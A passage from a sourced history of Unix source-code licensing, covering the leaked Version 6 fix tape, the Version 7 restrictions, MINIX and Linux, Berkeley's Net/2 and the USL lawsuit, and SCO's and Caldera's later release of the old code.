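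The evidence for the photocopies consists of individual owners and one queue at a conference. Nth-generation copies imply a chain of copying, and the owners worked in several countries and kinds of organisation. Nobody has shown that thousands of photocopies existed, although it is plausible. The evidence does show that the copying began within about two years and was still going on in 1990.

### The "50 fixes" tape

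AT&T gave licensees no bug fixes, but Thompson and his colleagues at Bell Labs kept improving the system every day. Thompson told Salus that the outside world ran on releases while Bell Labs ran on "a continuum". Soon after Version 6 came out, its licensees were using a kernel with faults that Bell Labs had already corrected.

In 1975, before a year of teaching at Berkeley, Thompson put together an up-to-date system to take with him. He also made a "diff" against Version 6, a file listing only the lines that differ between two versions of a program. A programmer who had Version 6 and the diff could make the same changes to their own copy. On the way to California, Thompson stopped at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign to see Greg Chesson, a doctoral student he hoped to recruit. He left the tape there and said he "wouldn't mind it if it got around". He thought he might have given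 it to other people too, "perhaps Katz".

Lou Katz, who ran an early Unix installation at Columbia University, told it differently. He said that Thompson collected the fixes on a tape and tried to send it out officially, but AT&T's lawyers "kept stalling and stalling and stalling". Then someone "found" a tape on Mountain Avenue, the street in Murray Hill, New Jersey, where Bell Labs had its headquarters. At a USENIX meeting in 1994, Katz admitted that he was the one who had found it. A telephone message had told him that he would find something of interest if he drove to Mountain Avenue at about two in the afternoon. He drove there from Manhattan with a colleague, Reidar Bornholdt, and found the tape in a can. Thompson said he had "no idea" how it had got there, and everyone laughed when Ritchie suggested that it had fallen from a truck.

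Both stories could be true. Thompson could have left one tape in Urbana while somebody at Bell Labs, quite possibly Thompson himself, arranged for Katz to collect another. Thompson's "no idea" at a birthday party for Unix was hardly a serious denial, and in his own account to Salus he was open about wanting the fixes to spread. Katz also suspected that people outside Bell had written many of the fixes. If so, AT&T's lawyers were holding back some fixes that its licensees had contributed.

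Katz is the only source for how the lawyers responded. He said that when they learned of the tape, they called every licensee, tried to find out how each had obtained it, and threatened "dire consequences" for anyone who did not destroy it. Katz did not tell them how he got it and doubted that anyone else did. He could have known firsthand only about his own call, and he disliked the lawyers, whom he accused of trying to kill Unix. But there were few enough licensees to call them all, and Katz had no obvious reason to invent the story.

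If AT&T tried to recall the tape, it failed. In November 1976 Mike O'Brien, who ran a software exchange for Unix users from the University of Illinois at Chicago Circle, announced that he had the diff. He had itemised about 50 changes and sent the list to Thompson to check. He offered the changes to users "by special request". Toomey (2019), in *Leaked patches... v6 to v6.5*, recalls finding a file of the changes in the Unix Archive in 2002. It was in a directory named after UNSW, which suggests the fixes had reached Lions's university too.

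### Copying between licensees and beyond them

Much of the copying of Unix software in the 1970s was legitimate. O'Brien's first exchange tape, in 1976, carried software from Harvard, and the second had contributions from RAND, Yale, the Naval Postgraduate School and other sites. In April 1976 Lew Law of Harvard offered to reproduce the whole Version 6 manual for other users. These organisations had licences, which sharing usually required.

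The fix tape also went to licensees, at least at first. They already had the rest of Version 6, so the tape revealed little to them that AT&T had been keeping secret. The release was unauthorised because Thompson gave out newer Bell Labs code without the lawyers' approval. It was a leak only in a limited sense, since he was helping the company's own licensees and its secrets stayed mostly among people who had promised to keep them.

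Photocopies of Lions's books are harder to classify. When Cole copied the official set for colleagues at Tektronix, he broke the Bell Labs rule against copying, as ber described it, but probably showed the code to nobody outside a licensed company. A student who left a licensed university and took a photocopy to an unlicensed employer would have carried the source outside the permitted group. Fair does not mention whether he was working under a licence in 1981, and the same goes for most people in the Cambridge queue. A photocopy is therefore weak evidence that the code had reached an unlicensed reader. Donaldson's request for a legal version is better evidence, and the 1994 posting leaves no doubt, though it contained only the commentary.

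AT&T was also less consistent than its contracts suggest. Thompson praised the commentary and wanted the fixes to circulate. McIlroy arranged for Bell Labs to distribute the books while its lawyers and administrators numbered the copies. A licensee who knew these researchers could easily conclude that the people who had written Unix did not mind the sharing.

### The notice on later tapes

Two slightly different copies of the Version 6 release survive. One is a set of disk images from Ritchie, and the other is a distribution tape from a user named Ken Wellsch. Noel, a contributor to the Unix Heritage Society mailing list, compared them and found the kernel source identical except for one file. In the Wellsch copy, that file contains four extra instructions that print a message at startup. The message, headed "RESTRICTED RIGHTS", says that a contract with Western Electric limits use, duplication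 and disclosure.

Noel concluded that AT&T's lawyers had demanded the addition after some tapes had already gone out. That is a reasonable guess, but no document confirms it or connects the notice to the photocopying or the fix tape. The wording closely resembles a standard label that US government procurement rules prescribed for software, so AT&T may simply have added it with government customers in mind. Anyone who started the machine saw a reminder that the code was restricted, but this did not prevent copying, since any licensee could delete the four lines from the source and recompile.

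## Stricter licences, rewritten systems and the Berkeley lawsuit, 1979 to 1994

With Version 7, in 1979, AT&T raised its prices for Unix and restricted what universities could do with the source code. Over the next twelve years, programmers outside the company wrote several systems that could replace Unix. One came from the University of California, Berkeley, which had held a Unix licence since 1973. AT&T's Unix subsidiary sued over it in 1992 and lost the first important ruling, partly because AT&T had distributed its source code without a copyright notice.

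### The Version 7 terms

The earlier university contract let a lecturer show Unix source code to a class, but the Version 7 contract removed or at least limited this right. According to Salus, the academic licence "no longer automatically permitted classroom use", and AT&T raised its fees at the same time. Andrew Tanenbaum, a computer scientist at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam who had been teaching from Version 6, described a complete ban on studying the source in courses. A correspondent in the exchange that Cole reproduced had heard of a clause forbidding courses even to describe the code, and called it the "John Lions clause".

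As Salus describes the rule, a university could still ask for permission, but Tanenbaum describes a stricter rule without that option. The contract would show which account is right, but copies are scarce. Reed (2019), in *where are v7 manual scans?*, asked other Unix historians for a copy because he had only the contracts of 1973 and 1974. The correspondent in Cole's exchange knew of a Version 7 educational licence signed on 20 February 1981, which belonged to the author of a thesis. The evidence for the classroom restriction is therefore people's recollections, though several people remembered it and Tanenbaum had to change his teaching because of it.

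Papers from the Berkeley lawsuit preserve parts of the licences for 32V, the VAX version of Version 7. Berkeley signed the first on 1 April 1979 for a computer in its chemistry department. According to a brief by the Regents of the University of California (1993), the university's governing body, a second licence in August 1981 covered a computer science machine and allowed "uses directly related to teaching and degree-granting programs". This does not contradict Tanenbaum, because students can use a system in a course without reading its source code.

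The evidence is also too thin to tell whether a university that accepted Version 7 lost its older, more generous licence. AT&T did replace old terms in this way later. Mitzi Bond, a witness for AT&T's side, testified that an agreement of November 1985 superseded the company's earlier ones. Its terms also governed 32V on any machine it covered, so a university that signed for new software could come under new rules for software it already had.

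Companies could now buy the right to resell Unix under terms closer to a standard contract. *Some Berkeley Unix history* puts the price of a Version 7 redistribution licence at $150,000 plus a fee for each processor, on a sliding scale based on how many the buyer needed. These figures, too, come from one participant's memory. The licence also removed the rule that tied the source code to a single machine. AT&T rewrote the business terms for its next commercial version, System III, and again for the releases of System V.

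### Later prices

By the Regents' account, the university paid about $1,500 for 32V, ten times the $150 that Western Electric had charged Nijmegen in 1974. The Regents still called the $1,500 fee nominal. They blamed the much higher prices that followed on the break-up of AT&T in January 1984, which left the company free to sell Unix for profit.

Judge Dickinson Debevoise, who heard the Berkeley lawsuit, wrote in *Unix System Laboratories, Inc. v. Berkeley Software Design, Inc* (1993) that a licence cost around $200,000 and that the cost excluded "all but the largest users". He took the figure from a sworn statement by Kirk McKusick, one of the Berkeley programmers. A 1992 trade-press report, *Unix pioneer ends BSD research*, gave the price of a source licence as $100,000. The lower figure has some support from an advertisement in which a company selling Berkeley's code for $995 claimed a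 99 per cent discount on System V, which implies a price of about $100,000. The two amounts may refer to different packages.

Companies had paid about $20,000 in 1975, so the commercial price had risen at least fivefold and perhaps tenfold, while US consumer prices rose about 2.6-fold. Buyers in 1992 got a much larger system, but the Regents pointed out that roughly half of it was Berkeley's code, for which AT&T paid no royalties.

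### Idris and Coherent

The first commercial substitutes appeared at about the same time as Version 7. P. J. Plauger, who had worked at Bell Labs, founded Whitesmiths in 1978 and began writing Idris, a close imitation of Version 6 that the company sold from 1979. Plauger started before the Version 7 terms existed, so the older restrictions are a more likely reason for writing Idris. They barred ordinary Unix licensees from selling copies of the system but did not stop a company from selling a system built from its own code.

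The Mark Williams Company of Chicago followed in 1980 with Coherent, which resembled Unix so closely that AT&T suspected copying. AT&T sent a small group to investigate, including Dennis Ritchie, who described the visit in a Usenet message many years later. Ritchie tried out Coherent and looked for oddities and mistakes that he knew from the Unix code. Shared mistakes would have suggested copying, because a programmer who writes a command from its manual will normally reproduce its intended behaviour but not its faults.

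Ritchie found nothing that Mark Williams had copied. He found it hard to believe that the company's programmers had written Coherent without studying Unix closely, and thought they might have written some parts with the Unix source nearby, but they had made the effort to rewrite the code. Coherent stayed on the market, and in 1993 the Regents still listed it among the systems compatible with Unix.

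The visit shows that Ritchie, AT&T's own expert, distinguished copying from rewriting, at least informally. He was prepared to accept a substitute written by people who had probably seen the original. AT&T's lawyers later took a much stricter view of Berkeley's programmers.

### MINIX and Linux

Tanenbaum responded to the Version 7 licence by writing his own system, MINIX, which he published in 1987 with a textbook that printed much of its source code. To a user it behaved like Version 7, but it contained no AT&T code, so students could read and change it without AT&T's permission. When Salus asked why he could no longer teach from Unix, Tanenbaum answered, "It was the new licensing restrictions." He explained in the textbook that AT&T had banned classroom study of the source code to protect its status as a trade secret.

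MINIX is the clearest case in which a restriction on Unix led someone to replace it. But it came eight years after Version 7, and for most of that time a lecturer who wanted students to read a working Unix-like system had few legal choices.

MINIX in turn helped produce Linux. Linus Torvalds, a student at the University of Helsinki, bought a personal computer and a copy of MINIX in 1991. Tanenbaum wanted to keep MINIX small enough to teach, and the publisher's terms did not let users freely distribute improved versions. Torvalds began writing his own kernel and announced it to MINIX users on Usenet in August 1991. He combined it with programs from the GNU project, which Richard Stallman had started in the 1980s to write a complete free replacement for Unix.

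The Version 7 licence therefore did contribute to Linux, but only indirectly. Torvalds was reacting to the limits of MINIX and the price of a commercial Unix for his computer, not to the licence's restriction on classroom use. He said in 1993 that he would probably never have started Linux if a free version of Berkeley's system had already existed for personal computers.

### Berkeley's right to its own additions

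According to *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix* (McKusick, 1999), Berkeley's programmers began by adding to Unix rather than trying to replace it. In 1977 a graduate student, Bill Joy, put together the first Berkeley Software Distribution (BSD), which contained a Pascal system and a text editor, and sent out about thirty free copies. By the end of 1979 Berkeley was distributing a complete system, with a kernel that added virtual memory to 32V. 4.2BSD, released in August 1983, included a faster file system and support for the protocols now used on the internet. More than 1,000 sites licensed it within eighteen months.

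These releases mixed Berkeley's code with AT&T's, so Berkeley supplied them only to sites that held an AT&T source licence. McKusick recalls that "bootleg copies" of a test version, meant only for local use in 1982, spread among sites that were tired of waiting for the finished release. He does not say whether any of those sites lacked an AT&T licence.

The contracts became important when people without such a licence asked for Berkeley's programs. The university raised the question with Western Electric as early as 1978, and the company replied that it took "no position" on software that Berkeley had developed, provided it contained none of AT&T's code, documents or "methods and concepts". The last condition could be very broad, since almost any program written for Unix uses some of its methods. But Western Electric had agreed to delete "methods and concepts" from the secrecy clause of Berkeley's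 Version 6 licence, so for that version the university had to keep little more than the code and the documents secret.

In July 1984 the university signed a System V licence that defined AT&T's software to include anything "based on" it. Read literally, this definition could have given AT&T control over programs that Berkeley had written entirely itself. The university asked for a meeting, which took place in March 1985, and in a letter that May AT&T confirmed that it claimed no ownership of Berkeley's modifications.

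The agreement of November 1985 put this into a standard form. Berkeley could modify the software and prepare derivative works, meaning new programs based on it. Any derivative that contained AT&T code counted as AT&T's software, and only licensees could have it. If Berkeley released enhancements without AT&T code, it had to make them available to anyone, without restrictions on use or copying. Otis Wilson, who had managed AT&T's software licensing, testified that the clause meant "what's yours is yours and what's ours is ours". In their *License Agreement* (1986) for Berkeley's releases, AT&T and the University of California named the university as owner of its additions to 32V.

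AT&T had good reason to accept such terms, because it could put Berkeley's improvements into its own product. The company also left Berkeley a legal way out of the licence. If the university replaced all the AT&T code in BSD, it could give the complete system to anyone.

### Net/1 and Net/2

Makers of network equipment for personal computers wanted to use Berkeley's networking code without paying for an AT&T licence, which by then included a charge for every copy sold. Berkeley had developed this code with outside contributors, and none of it came from 32V. The university released it separately as Networking Release 1, or Net/1. McKusick dates the release to June 1989, but the Regents' brief and Salus both give November 1988, which is more likely to be right.

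Anyone could use, change and redistribute Net/1, even in a commercial product, as long as they kept the copyright notices and credited the university. Several hundred organisations paid Berkeley $1,000 for a tape, although any recipient could legally copy it for others at no charge. The university sent AT&T at least three copies and received no complaint.

Keith Bostic, a Berkeley programmer, then proposed releasing much more of the system. McKusick and his colleague Mike Karels thought the job was too big. They agreed to deal with the kernel if Bostic could find replacements for hundreds of utility programs and the C library, but privately expected to hear no more about it. Bostic asked volunteers to rewrite the utilities from their published descriptions, in return for a credit. Within eighteen months they had replaced nearly all the important ones.

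Karels, McKusick and Bostic spent several months going through the rest of the code file by file, removing what came from 32V. They could not easily rewrite the last six kernel files, so they left them out. The university released the remainder in June 1991 as Networking Release 2, or Net/2.

Only part of Net/2 was rebuilt independently. Unlike the utilities, the kernel began as AT&T's code, which Berkeley replaced gradually, and the people who did the final sorting had worked with that code for years. As a precaution, the university's lawyers supplied criteria for identifying AT&T's material. McKusick stated in court papers that Berkeley also repeatedly asked AT&T's licensing office to review the software. The office allegedly refused, though it had reviewed software for others.

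About 120 firms signed an agreement to use Net/2, by Debevoise's count. Many more people got it from UUNET, an electronic exchange for Unix users, where any subscriber could copy it anonymously. AT&T's side had also downloaded a copy. When lawyers asked Bostic how many people had copied it from UUNET, he replied, "I've been told it's in the tens of thousands." His figure was second-hand, and the anonymous copying made it difficult to check. Lawyers for Berkeley Software Design, the company that USL sued, claimed that hundreds of thousands of copies were in circulation. A large number suited their argument that it was too late to stop the code from spreading.

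By McKusick's account, the programmer Bill Jolitz wrote replacements for all six missing files within six months, and he put a complete system for personal computers, 386BSD, on the internet for anyone to download. Its users formed two groups, NetBSD and FreeBSD, to maintain and improve it. Berkeley Software Design, usually called BSDI, sold a supported commercial version with source code for $995 from January 1992.

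### The lawsuit

By then AT&T had moved its Unix business into a subsidiary, Unix System Laboratories (USL). BSDI's advertisements invited readers to call 1-800-ITS-UNIX, and USL demanded that BSDI stop using the number and the Unix name. On 20 April 1992 USL sued BSDI for infringing copyright and taking trade secrets, and asked the court to order BSDI to stop using the number immediately. Nine days later BSDI agreed to give up the number, but the rest of the case continued. On 24 July USL amended its complaint to add the university's Regents.

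McKusick attributes the change to an early hearing. By his account, BSDI argued that it had only added six files to what Berkeley gave away, and the judge told USL to base its case on those six files or see it dismissed. USL chose to sue Berkeley as well. The docket of the U.S. District Court, District of New Jersey, *Unix Systems v. Berkeley Software, et al* (1992), does not support this account well. It lists no such ruling before USL amended its complaint, and the court had postponed its hearing on BSDI's motion to dismiss until August. McKusick was writing seven years later and may have conflated a judge's informal remark with a formal decision.

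Each side described the other as dishonest. USL alleged an "illicit scheme" in which Berkeley programmers had used the university's resources and its educational licence to start a business. BSDI's lawyers replied that no Berkeley programmer had any stake in the company until after the release of Net/2. The programmers had discussed a possible company with BSDI's future president in January 1991, while they were finishing the release, but declined at that point to join or invest.

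USL also wanted the court to stop BSDI from employing anyone with past access to Unix source code. BSDI's lawyers said this would have meant dismissing its entire staff. They reported that USL considered such programmers "mentally contaminated" and unable to write a similar system without using AT&T's secrets. Thousands of people had read the source at universities, so the claim affected much of the profession. Wagner (1992), in *USL Lawsuit Targets UC At Berkeley, BSDI*, reported that some programmers feared the case could make inexpensive or free versions of Unix impossible.

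In November USL asked for a preliminary injunction that would have stopped BSDI from distributing its source code until the trial. The university had already stopped distributing Net/2 voluntarily. Debevoise heard the arguments on 22 January 1993, not in December 1992 as McKusick remembered. He dated his opinion 3 March, and the court filed it the next day.

### How much code Net/2 shared with 32V

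To get the injunction, USL had to show that it would probably win at trial and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. It hired a professor, John Carson, who spent more than 400 hours comparing Net/2 with 32V.

Debevoise accepted that Net/2 was descended from 32V but found that very little of the older system remained. Excluding comments and header files, which hold definitions that many programs share, the kernels had 56 lines in common out of about 231,000, or 0.024 per cent. Outside the kernel, the overlap was 130 lines out of 1.3 million, or 0.01 per cent.

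These figures probably came from the defence, since Debevoise had just cited a joint statement by McKusick and Bostic. They also leave out the material Carson relied on most. Carson counted 80 files, out of about 8,000, that were "littered" with names and comments matching 32V. About 30 per cent of the internal functions had the same names in both systems, though no outside program needed them. Berkeley could easily have changed these names, so they are good evidence of where Net/2 came from. But the shared names did not make the program work, and all the alleged overlaps together were probably below 1 per cent of the total.

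Both sides had argued that the kind of overlap mattered more than the amount, and Debevoise agreed, so he did not decide the case on these percentages. A few copied lines could in principle contain a valuable secret.

### The missing copyright notice

USL first had to show that it owned a valid copyright in 32V. It had registered the copyright in 1992, so the law presumed it was valid unless BSDI could prove otherwise. BSDI's lawyers argued that AT&T had lost the copyright by distributing the source code to thousands of licensees without a copyright notice. AT&T had begun distributing 32V in 1978, when anyone who published a work in the United States without a notice could lose the copyright.

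Under the law, an owner could keep the copyright if only a relatively small number of copies lacked the notice, or if someone else had left it off in breach of a written agreement. An owner could also repair the omission by registering the work within five years and making a reasonable effort to add notices to the copies already distributed. None of these provisions helped USL, because thousands of copies lacked the notice and no contract obliged licensees to add it. AT&T had until 1983 to register 32V, but USL registered it in 1992.

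USL's remaining argument was that it had never published 32V. Courts did not count a work as published if its owner had given it only to a selected group, for a limited purpose and with no right to pass it on, as when an author lends a manuscript to a few friends. They called this "limited publication". USL said it had supplied the code only to educational institutions, government agencies and carefully screened companies, all bound by contract.

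USL's staff had testified that they screened each company by checking which product it needed, whether it could pay and whether it would look after the code, including whether its country protected trade secrets. Judge Debevoise compared this to the checks anyone makes before renting out property. If such checks were enough to create a selected group, he reasoned, almost every tenant would belong to one. The statute counted renting, leasing and lending to the public as publication, and he doubted that Congress had meant to exempt owners who turned away irresponsible customers. He concluded that USL had not shown that it would probably succeed in defending its copyright.

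The opinion does not discuss why AT&T had left off the copyright notice. If AT&T did so to protect its claim that the code was secret, as Tech Monitor reported, the decision badly backfired, because it gave up a protection that would have worked against people who had never signed a licence to strengthen one that depended on controlling thousands of licensees.

AT&T's decision to distribute 32V without a copyright notice was more reasonable in 1978 than it looks now. Congress did not specify how copyright applied to computer programs until 1980, and AT&T had far fewer licensees in 1978 than it did later. Continuing to omit the notice as the number of licensees grew was a more avoidable mistake.

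### What remained secret

Debevoise devoted a substantial part of his opinion to trade secrets, although Tech Monitor quoted USL's chief lawyer as saying that the court had not been asked to rule on them. He rejected the argument that federal copyright law preempted USL's trade secret claim, and agreed with USL that an owner can share a secret with people who promise to protect it. Licensing the code to so many people had therefore harmed USL's copyright more than its trade secrets.

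USL still had to identify something in Net/2 that was secret and gave its holder a business advantage. File names, function names and the contents of header files did not qualify, because AT&T had distributed 32V object code since 1984 without restricting its redistribution, and anyone could print these items from it. The comments might have been secret, but they did not affect how the program ran and gave BSDI no real advantage.

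The working instructions were harder to judge. Carson gave examples of functions that he thought Berkeley had copied, and the defence experts explained how a programmer could have written them from public information. Carson then found more examples, which the defence also answered. Debevoise observed that the side with the last word seemed to win. The defence admitted copying one file directly, for a program called CPIO, but the parties disagreed about whether AT&T had asked for it.

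USL had a better argument about the system as a whole. Textbooks might explain every part of Unix, but Debevoise saw "an enormous difference" between building a system from textbooks and downloading one that already worked. A programmer working from textbooks could spend a long time writing and testing without being sure of success. The overall organisation of 32V might therefore be a secret even if all its parts were public.

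This argument failed because of the contracts and a lack of evidence. Berkeley's licence let it publish derivatives once it had removed AT&T's proprietary material. It had been doing so since 1987, apparently without objection, and each release must have revealed something about how 32V was organised. Debevoise refused the injunction because he could not tell whether Net/2 contained any secrets, which meant that USL had not met its burden. He did not rule out that 32V contained some.

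USL asked him to reconsider, and he refused on 30 March. Tech Monitor reported that BSDI, which had been under temporary restrictions, was preparing to ship its finished product and had hundreds of orders.

### The settlement

The university sued USL in turn in 1993, basing its complaint on the 1986 licence, which let AT&T use Berkeley's code if it gave proper credit (University of California, 1993). McKusick says the university wanted USL to reprint its manuals with the missing credits and announce the omission in full-page newspaper advertisements. USL now risked losing its own suit and being embarrassed by the university's.

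Novell, a networking company, bought USL from AT&T that year. Its chief executive, Ray Noorda, said publicly that he would rather compete in the marketplace than in court. Talks began in the summer, and the parties settled in early 1994. According to the press release that Demetriou (1994) forwarded in *UCB/USL lawsuit settled*, the university agreed to restrict further use and distribution of certain Net/2 files. It would publish a new version, 4.4BSD-Lite, that required no USL licence or royalties. USL agreed to put the university's copyright notice on certain files in its system and to credit Berkeley's work.

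According to McKusick, Berkeley removed three of 18,000 files, made minor changes to others and added USL copyright notices to about 70, which anyone could still redistribute. USL promised not to sue organisations that based their systems on 4.4BSD-Lite. BSDI settled on 4 February and agreed to replace its product with one built on the new release, according to NetBSD's *USL lawsuit*. It could keep selling the old version for a limited time, with some parts in object code only. The settlement's other terms were confidential. The text of the university's agreement became public years later through California's public records law, as OSnews reported in *usl vs regents of california settlement agreement unsealed*.

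On 7 February the court dismissed all the claims and, at the parties' request, vacated the orders refusing the injunction and reconsideration, cancelling the orders' legal effect. Debevoise's conclusions about copyright and secrecy were preliminary, and no trial or appeal tested them.

Berkeley released 4.4BSD-Lite in June 1994, together with a full version for USL licence holders. Everyone who had built on Net/2 had to start again from the new code and add their own changes. McKusick thought this was worth the delay because it brought the separate groups up to date with three years of work at Berkeley.

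Some BSD users believed that BSD had lost its lead over Linux because of the lawsuit. Wes Peters, quoted on Softpanorama's *att lawsuit as a launcher for linux*, recalled that about 100 programmers on Usenet were improving BSD in late 1991 and that the suit then discouraged people. This is plausible, since for almost two years nobody could be sure that Net/2 was legal to use. But Torvalds had released Linux seven months before USL sued, so the lawsuit can help explain only Linux's later growth. Linux users also received Berkeley's work, and McKusick estimated in 1999 that about half the utilities packaged with Linux came from BSD.

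## The release of the old Unix source, 1996 to 2002

The 1994 settlement let anyone use Berkeley's code, but AT&T's own source was still under licence. *Saving UNIX from /dev/null* (Toomey, 1999) reports that to read it legally, a person had to work for an institution with a source licence or buy a new licence for tens of thousands of dollars. Version 6 was almost twenty years old by then. Its owners relaxed the restrictions in four steps.

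| Date | What outsiders could get | Time since Version 6 (May 1975) |
|---|---|---|
| July 1996 | The Lions book, with most of the kernel source on paper | 21 years 2 months |
| March 1998 | A personal source licence for $100 | 22 years 10 months |
| April 2000 | A personal source licence for nothing | 24 years 11 months |
| January 2002 | The right to use, change and redistribute the source for any purpose | 26 years 8 months |

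Novell sold the Unix business to the Santa Cruz Operation (SCO), a California software company, in 1995. Caldera, a Utah company that sold a version of Linux, took it over from SCO in 2001. Caldera later renamed itself the SCO Group, so the two companies are easy to confuse.

### The Lions book in print

Lions and Salus began lobbying Novell in 1995 to allow proper publication of the commentary. Ritchie pressed each owner of the code in turn, according to Publishers Weekly. Novell had not agreed by the time it sold the business to SCO, which then gave permission. Peer-to-Peer Communications, a small publisher, brought out the commentary and the source together in July 1996, hurrying because Lions was seriously ill. He died in December 1998, and a year later the book was in its third printing, at $29.95.

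SCO's conditions barred readers from converting the source to machine-readable form, so someone who bought the book could study the Version 6 kernel but could not legally type it in and run it. Fair complained of a "nasty license" that allowed only educational use.

Reid thought Fair was being unkind to SCO. He replied that the company's chief executive had got the lawyers to allow the book, and that the conditions were probably a formality to satisfy them. The printed code did not compile, and Reid knew of no untapped market for software that ran on a PDP-11 with 64K of memory.

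### SCO's refusal and the petition

In early 1996 Toomey and Steven Schultz, who maintained Berkeley's system for the PDP-11, asked SCO to make the old source freely available. SCO refused. Toomey quotes the company's first answer in *use the source, Luke! again*: "this will dilute the trade secrets we have in UNIX". SCO added that a release would not be economically viable.

The first reason had some basis. SCO was selling newer versions of Unix based on the old ones, and publishing the old source could expose whatever code they still shared. But the company was about to let a publisher print most of the Version 6 kernel. In 1996 it also issued free binary licences for Versions 5, 6 and 7 (Toomey, 2001, *Old PUPS and TUHS News*), so hobbyists could run these systems before they could legally have the source files.

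Toomey and others had formed the PDP Unix Preservation Society, now the Unix Heritage Society, to collect old versions and campaign for access to them. Once its members saw that SCO would not give the source away, they asked for a cheap licence instead. More than 120 people answered a survey about acceptable terms, and most said they would sign if the price was under $200.

Toomey's draft, *Petition to SCO for licenses* (1997), conceded nearly everything SCO might have worried about. The signatories would accept a ban on commercial use and on showing the source to anyone without a licence, and SCO would not have to supply the software. The draft pointed out that the PDP-11 versions were essentially obsolete, that better Unix-like systems were available free with source, and that the Version 6 source was already in print with SCO's permission.

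The society announced the petition on 2 July 1997. It started with roughly 100 names carried over from the survey and passed 200 within five days and 300 by 20 July, according to the log in TUHS's *PDP-11 UNIX Source License Petition* (1997). Toomey later put the total at nearly 400. Few of Unix's millions of users signed, but the signatories included several people who had helped develop the early system.

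### From $100 to no charge

SCO took eight months to answer the petition with a licence. One employee, writing unofficially, was happy for the petitioners to have the code but did not want SCO to "lose any legal control of the 'secrets'". The employee also thought SCO might still have obligations to other companies under old contracts.

SCO's first legal draft, in September 1997, tied the software to one computer in one country. These limits were leftovers pasted in from AT&T's old licences, and SCO removed them. In November another employee explained that the company was busy "keeping the evil empire at bay", presumably meaning Microsoft, and that this slowed non-critical decisions.

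SCO made the licence available on 10 March 1998. For $100, an individual could use and modify, for non-commercial purposes, Versions 1 to 7, 32V and the systems derived from them that ran on the PDP-11. Licensees could share the source only with other licensees. Including 32V mattered because people needed a licence for it to legally obtain many of Berkeley's older releases.

SCO sold only the licences, and the society's volunteers copied the software onto CDs and tapes. Toomey gave people access to the online archive only after he had received a paper copy of their licence. SCO sent him copies of the new licences by international courier. By January 1999 SCO had sold just over 120 licences for a total of about $12,000, less than AT&T had charged one company in 1975.

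In April 2000 SCO announced that it would drop the fee and let people download the code for "educational and non-commercial use". Toomey, who forwarded the announcement in *SCO Ancient UNIX license now free* (2000), warned that people still needed a licence. By mid-May they could click a button on SCO's website to get one, and doing so also gave them access to the society's archive.

The click-through terms were surprisingly strict. A copy of the licence in Caldera's name required users to keep the source confidential, including its "methods or concepts", a phrase that had troubled university lawyers in the 1970s. Before giving the source to another licensee, a user had to ask the company for written verification of that person's licence, whereas AT&T's licensees had relied on a photocopied signature page. It is difficult to see what secrecy these clauses could protect when almost anyone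 could obtain the code by agreeing to them.

### Caldera's 2002 licence

Toomey still described the old source as "not yet completely Open Source" in the slides for a 2001 talk, *Making Closed Source UNIX Open Again*. Caldera was about to take over, and the society was pressing for licence terms like those Berkeley used for BSD.

In a letter to "UNIX enthusiasts" dated 23 January 2002, Bill Broderick, Caldera's director of licensing services, granted everyone the right to use, modify and redistribute Unix Versions 1 to 7 and 32V without a fee (Caldera, 2002). The letter requires users to keep the copyright notice and to credit the company in advertising. It does not limit commercial use or require anyone to keep the code secret.

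Caldera excluded System III and System V, AT&T's later commercial versions. The earlier $100 licence was slightly more generous, because its wording implicitly covered the PDP-11 version of System III, as Toomey (2003) noted in *SCO & Caldera?*. But in March 2003 Toomey pointed out that anyone could download the System III source from the company's own website without accepting a licence. He had told the company about this many months earlier, and the source was still there.

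Caldera also did not promise that it could supply any of the code. In the covering email, *Liberal license for ancient UNIX sources* (2002), its product manager Dion Johnson admitted that the company had no "well regulated archive" of the old releases. Caldera relied on enthusiasts and the original authors to work out what still existed, even though AT&T, its predecessor as owner, had once tried to account for every machine that held the code.

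### Why the owners agreed

The old source had very little commercial value left. The best evidence is that every one of these licences excluded System V, the basis of the Unix products that SCO and Caldera still sold. Salus and Toomey argue in *UNIX Methods and Concepts* (2006) that the early source had never contained any significantly important algorithms. They were writing against the SCO Group's later lawsuits and had a reason to play down the code's value, but Lions had also remarked in 1977 on how simple the code's methods were.

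Free substitutes had removed most of the old source's remaining value. By 1998 a company that wanted a free Unix-like system could use Linux or BSD, and was unlikely to choose a kernel written for a 1970s minicomputer. *Ancient UNIX Released Under What Terms?* (Jones, 2003) quotes Ian Darwin, a programmer and writer, who thought the 2002 release was less significant than it would have been ten years earlier, when it would have spared Berkeley a lawsuit.

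Low value only partly explains the decision, because an owner can easily leave worthless code unreleased. Novell held the rights for over two years and released nothing. SCO had little to lose in 1996 but did not issue the $100 licence until 1998. The petition gave SCO's staff something to show their lawyers, and the society's volunteers did nearly all the work of distribution.

Allies inside the companies also helped. Toomey credits Mike Tilson and Doug Michels, two old Unix programmers at SCO, with winning approval for the Lions book. Johnson argued for the licences at SCO and stayed on after Caldera took over, when he announced the free release. One of the SCO employees who answered the petition expected good publicity from it, and Caldera, as a Linux company, had reasons to want the goodwill of open-source programmers. Without people like Johnson, the release might have come years later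 or not happened at all.

### Did Caldera have the right to release it?

By 2002 the Unix business was earning less than its owner had hoped. The owner, renamed the SCO Group, began demanding licence fees from companies that used Linux, claiming that Linux contained Unix code. In March 2003 it sued IBM, alleging that IBM had contributed some of that code.

The free release was now inconvenient for the SCO Group, and in August 2003 its spokesman, Blake Stowell, said that Caldera had allowed only non-commercial use, and only of the 16-bit versions. Marti, in *SCO Claims 2002 UNIX Source Release Was "Non-Commercial"*, checked this against the letter, which does not forbid commercial use and lists the 32-bit 32V by name. Jones suggested that the company had confused the letter with the licence of 2000, which did forbid commercial use. That would explain the mistake about commercial use but not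 the one about versions, since both licences covered 32V. The dispute mattered in practice because the SCO Group had displayed code as evidence of copying, and the programmer Eric Raymond traced that code to 32V.

A more serious doubt came from the SCO Group's dispute with Novell. The 1995 sale contract excluded "all copyrights" from the assets Novell was transferring. An amendment in October 1996 made an exception for copyrights that SCO needed to exercise its rights in the business. The SCO Group said the amendment corrected a drafting error. Novell's witnesses said the company had deliberately kept the copyrights to protect its income from existing licences, because SCO could not afford to buy the whole business.

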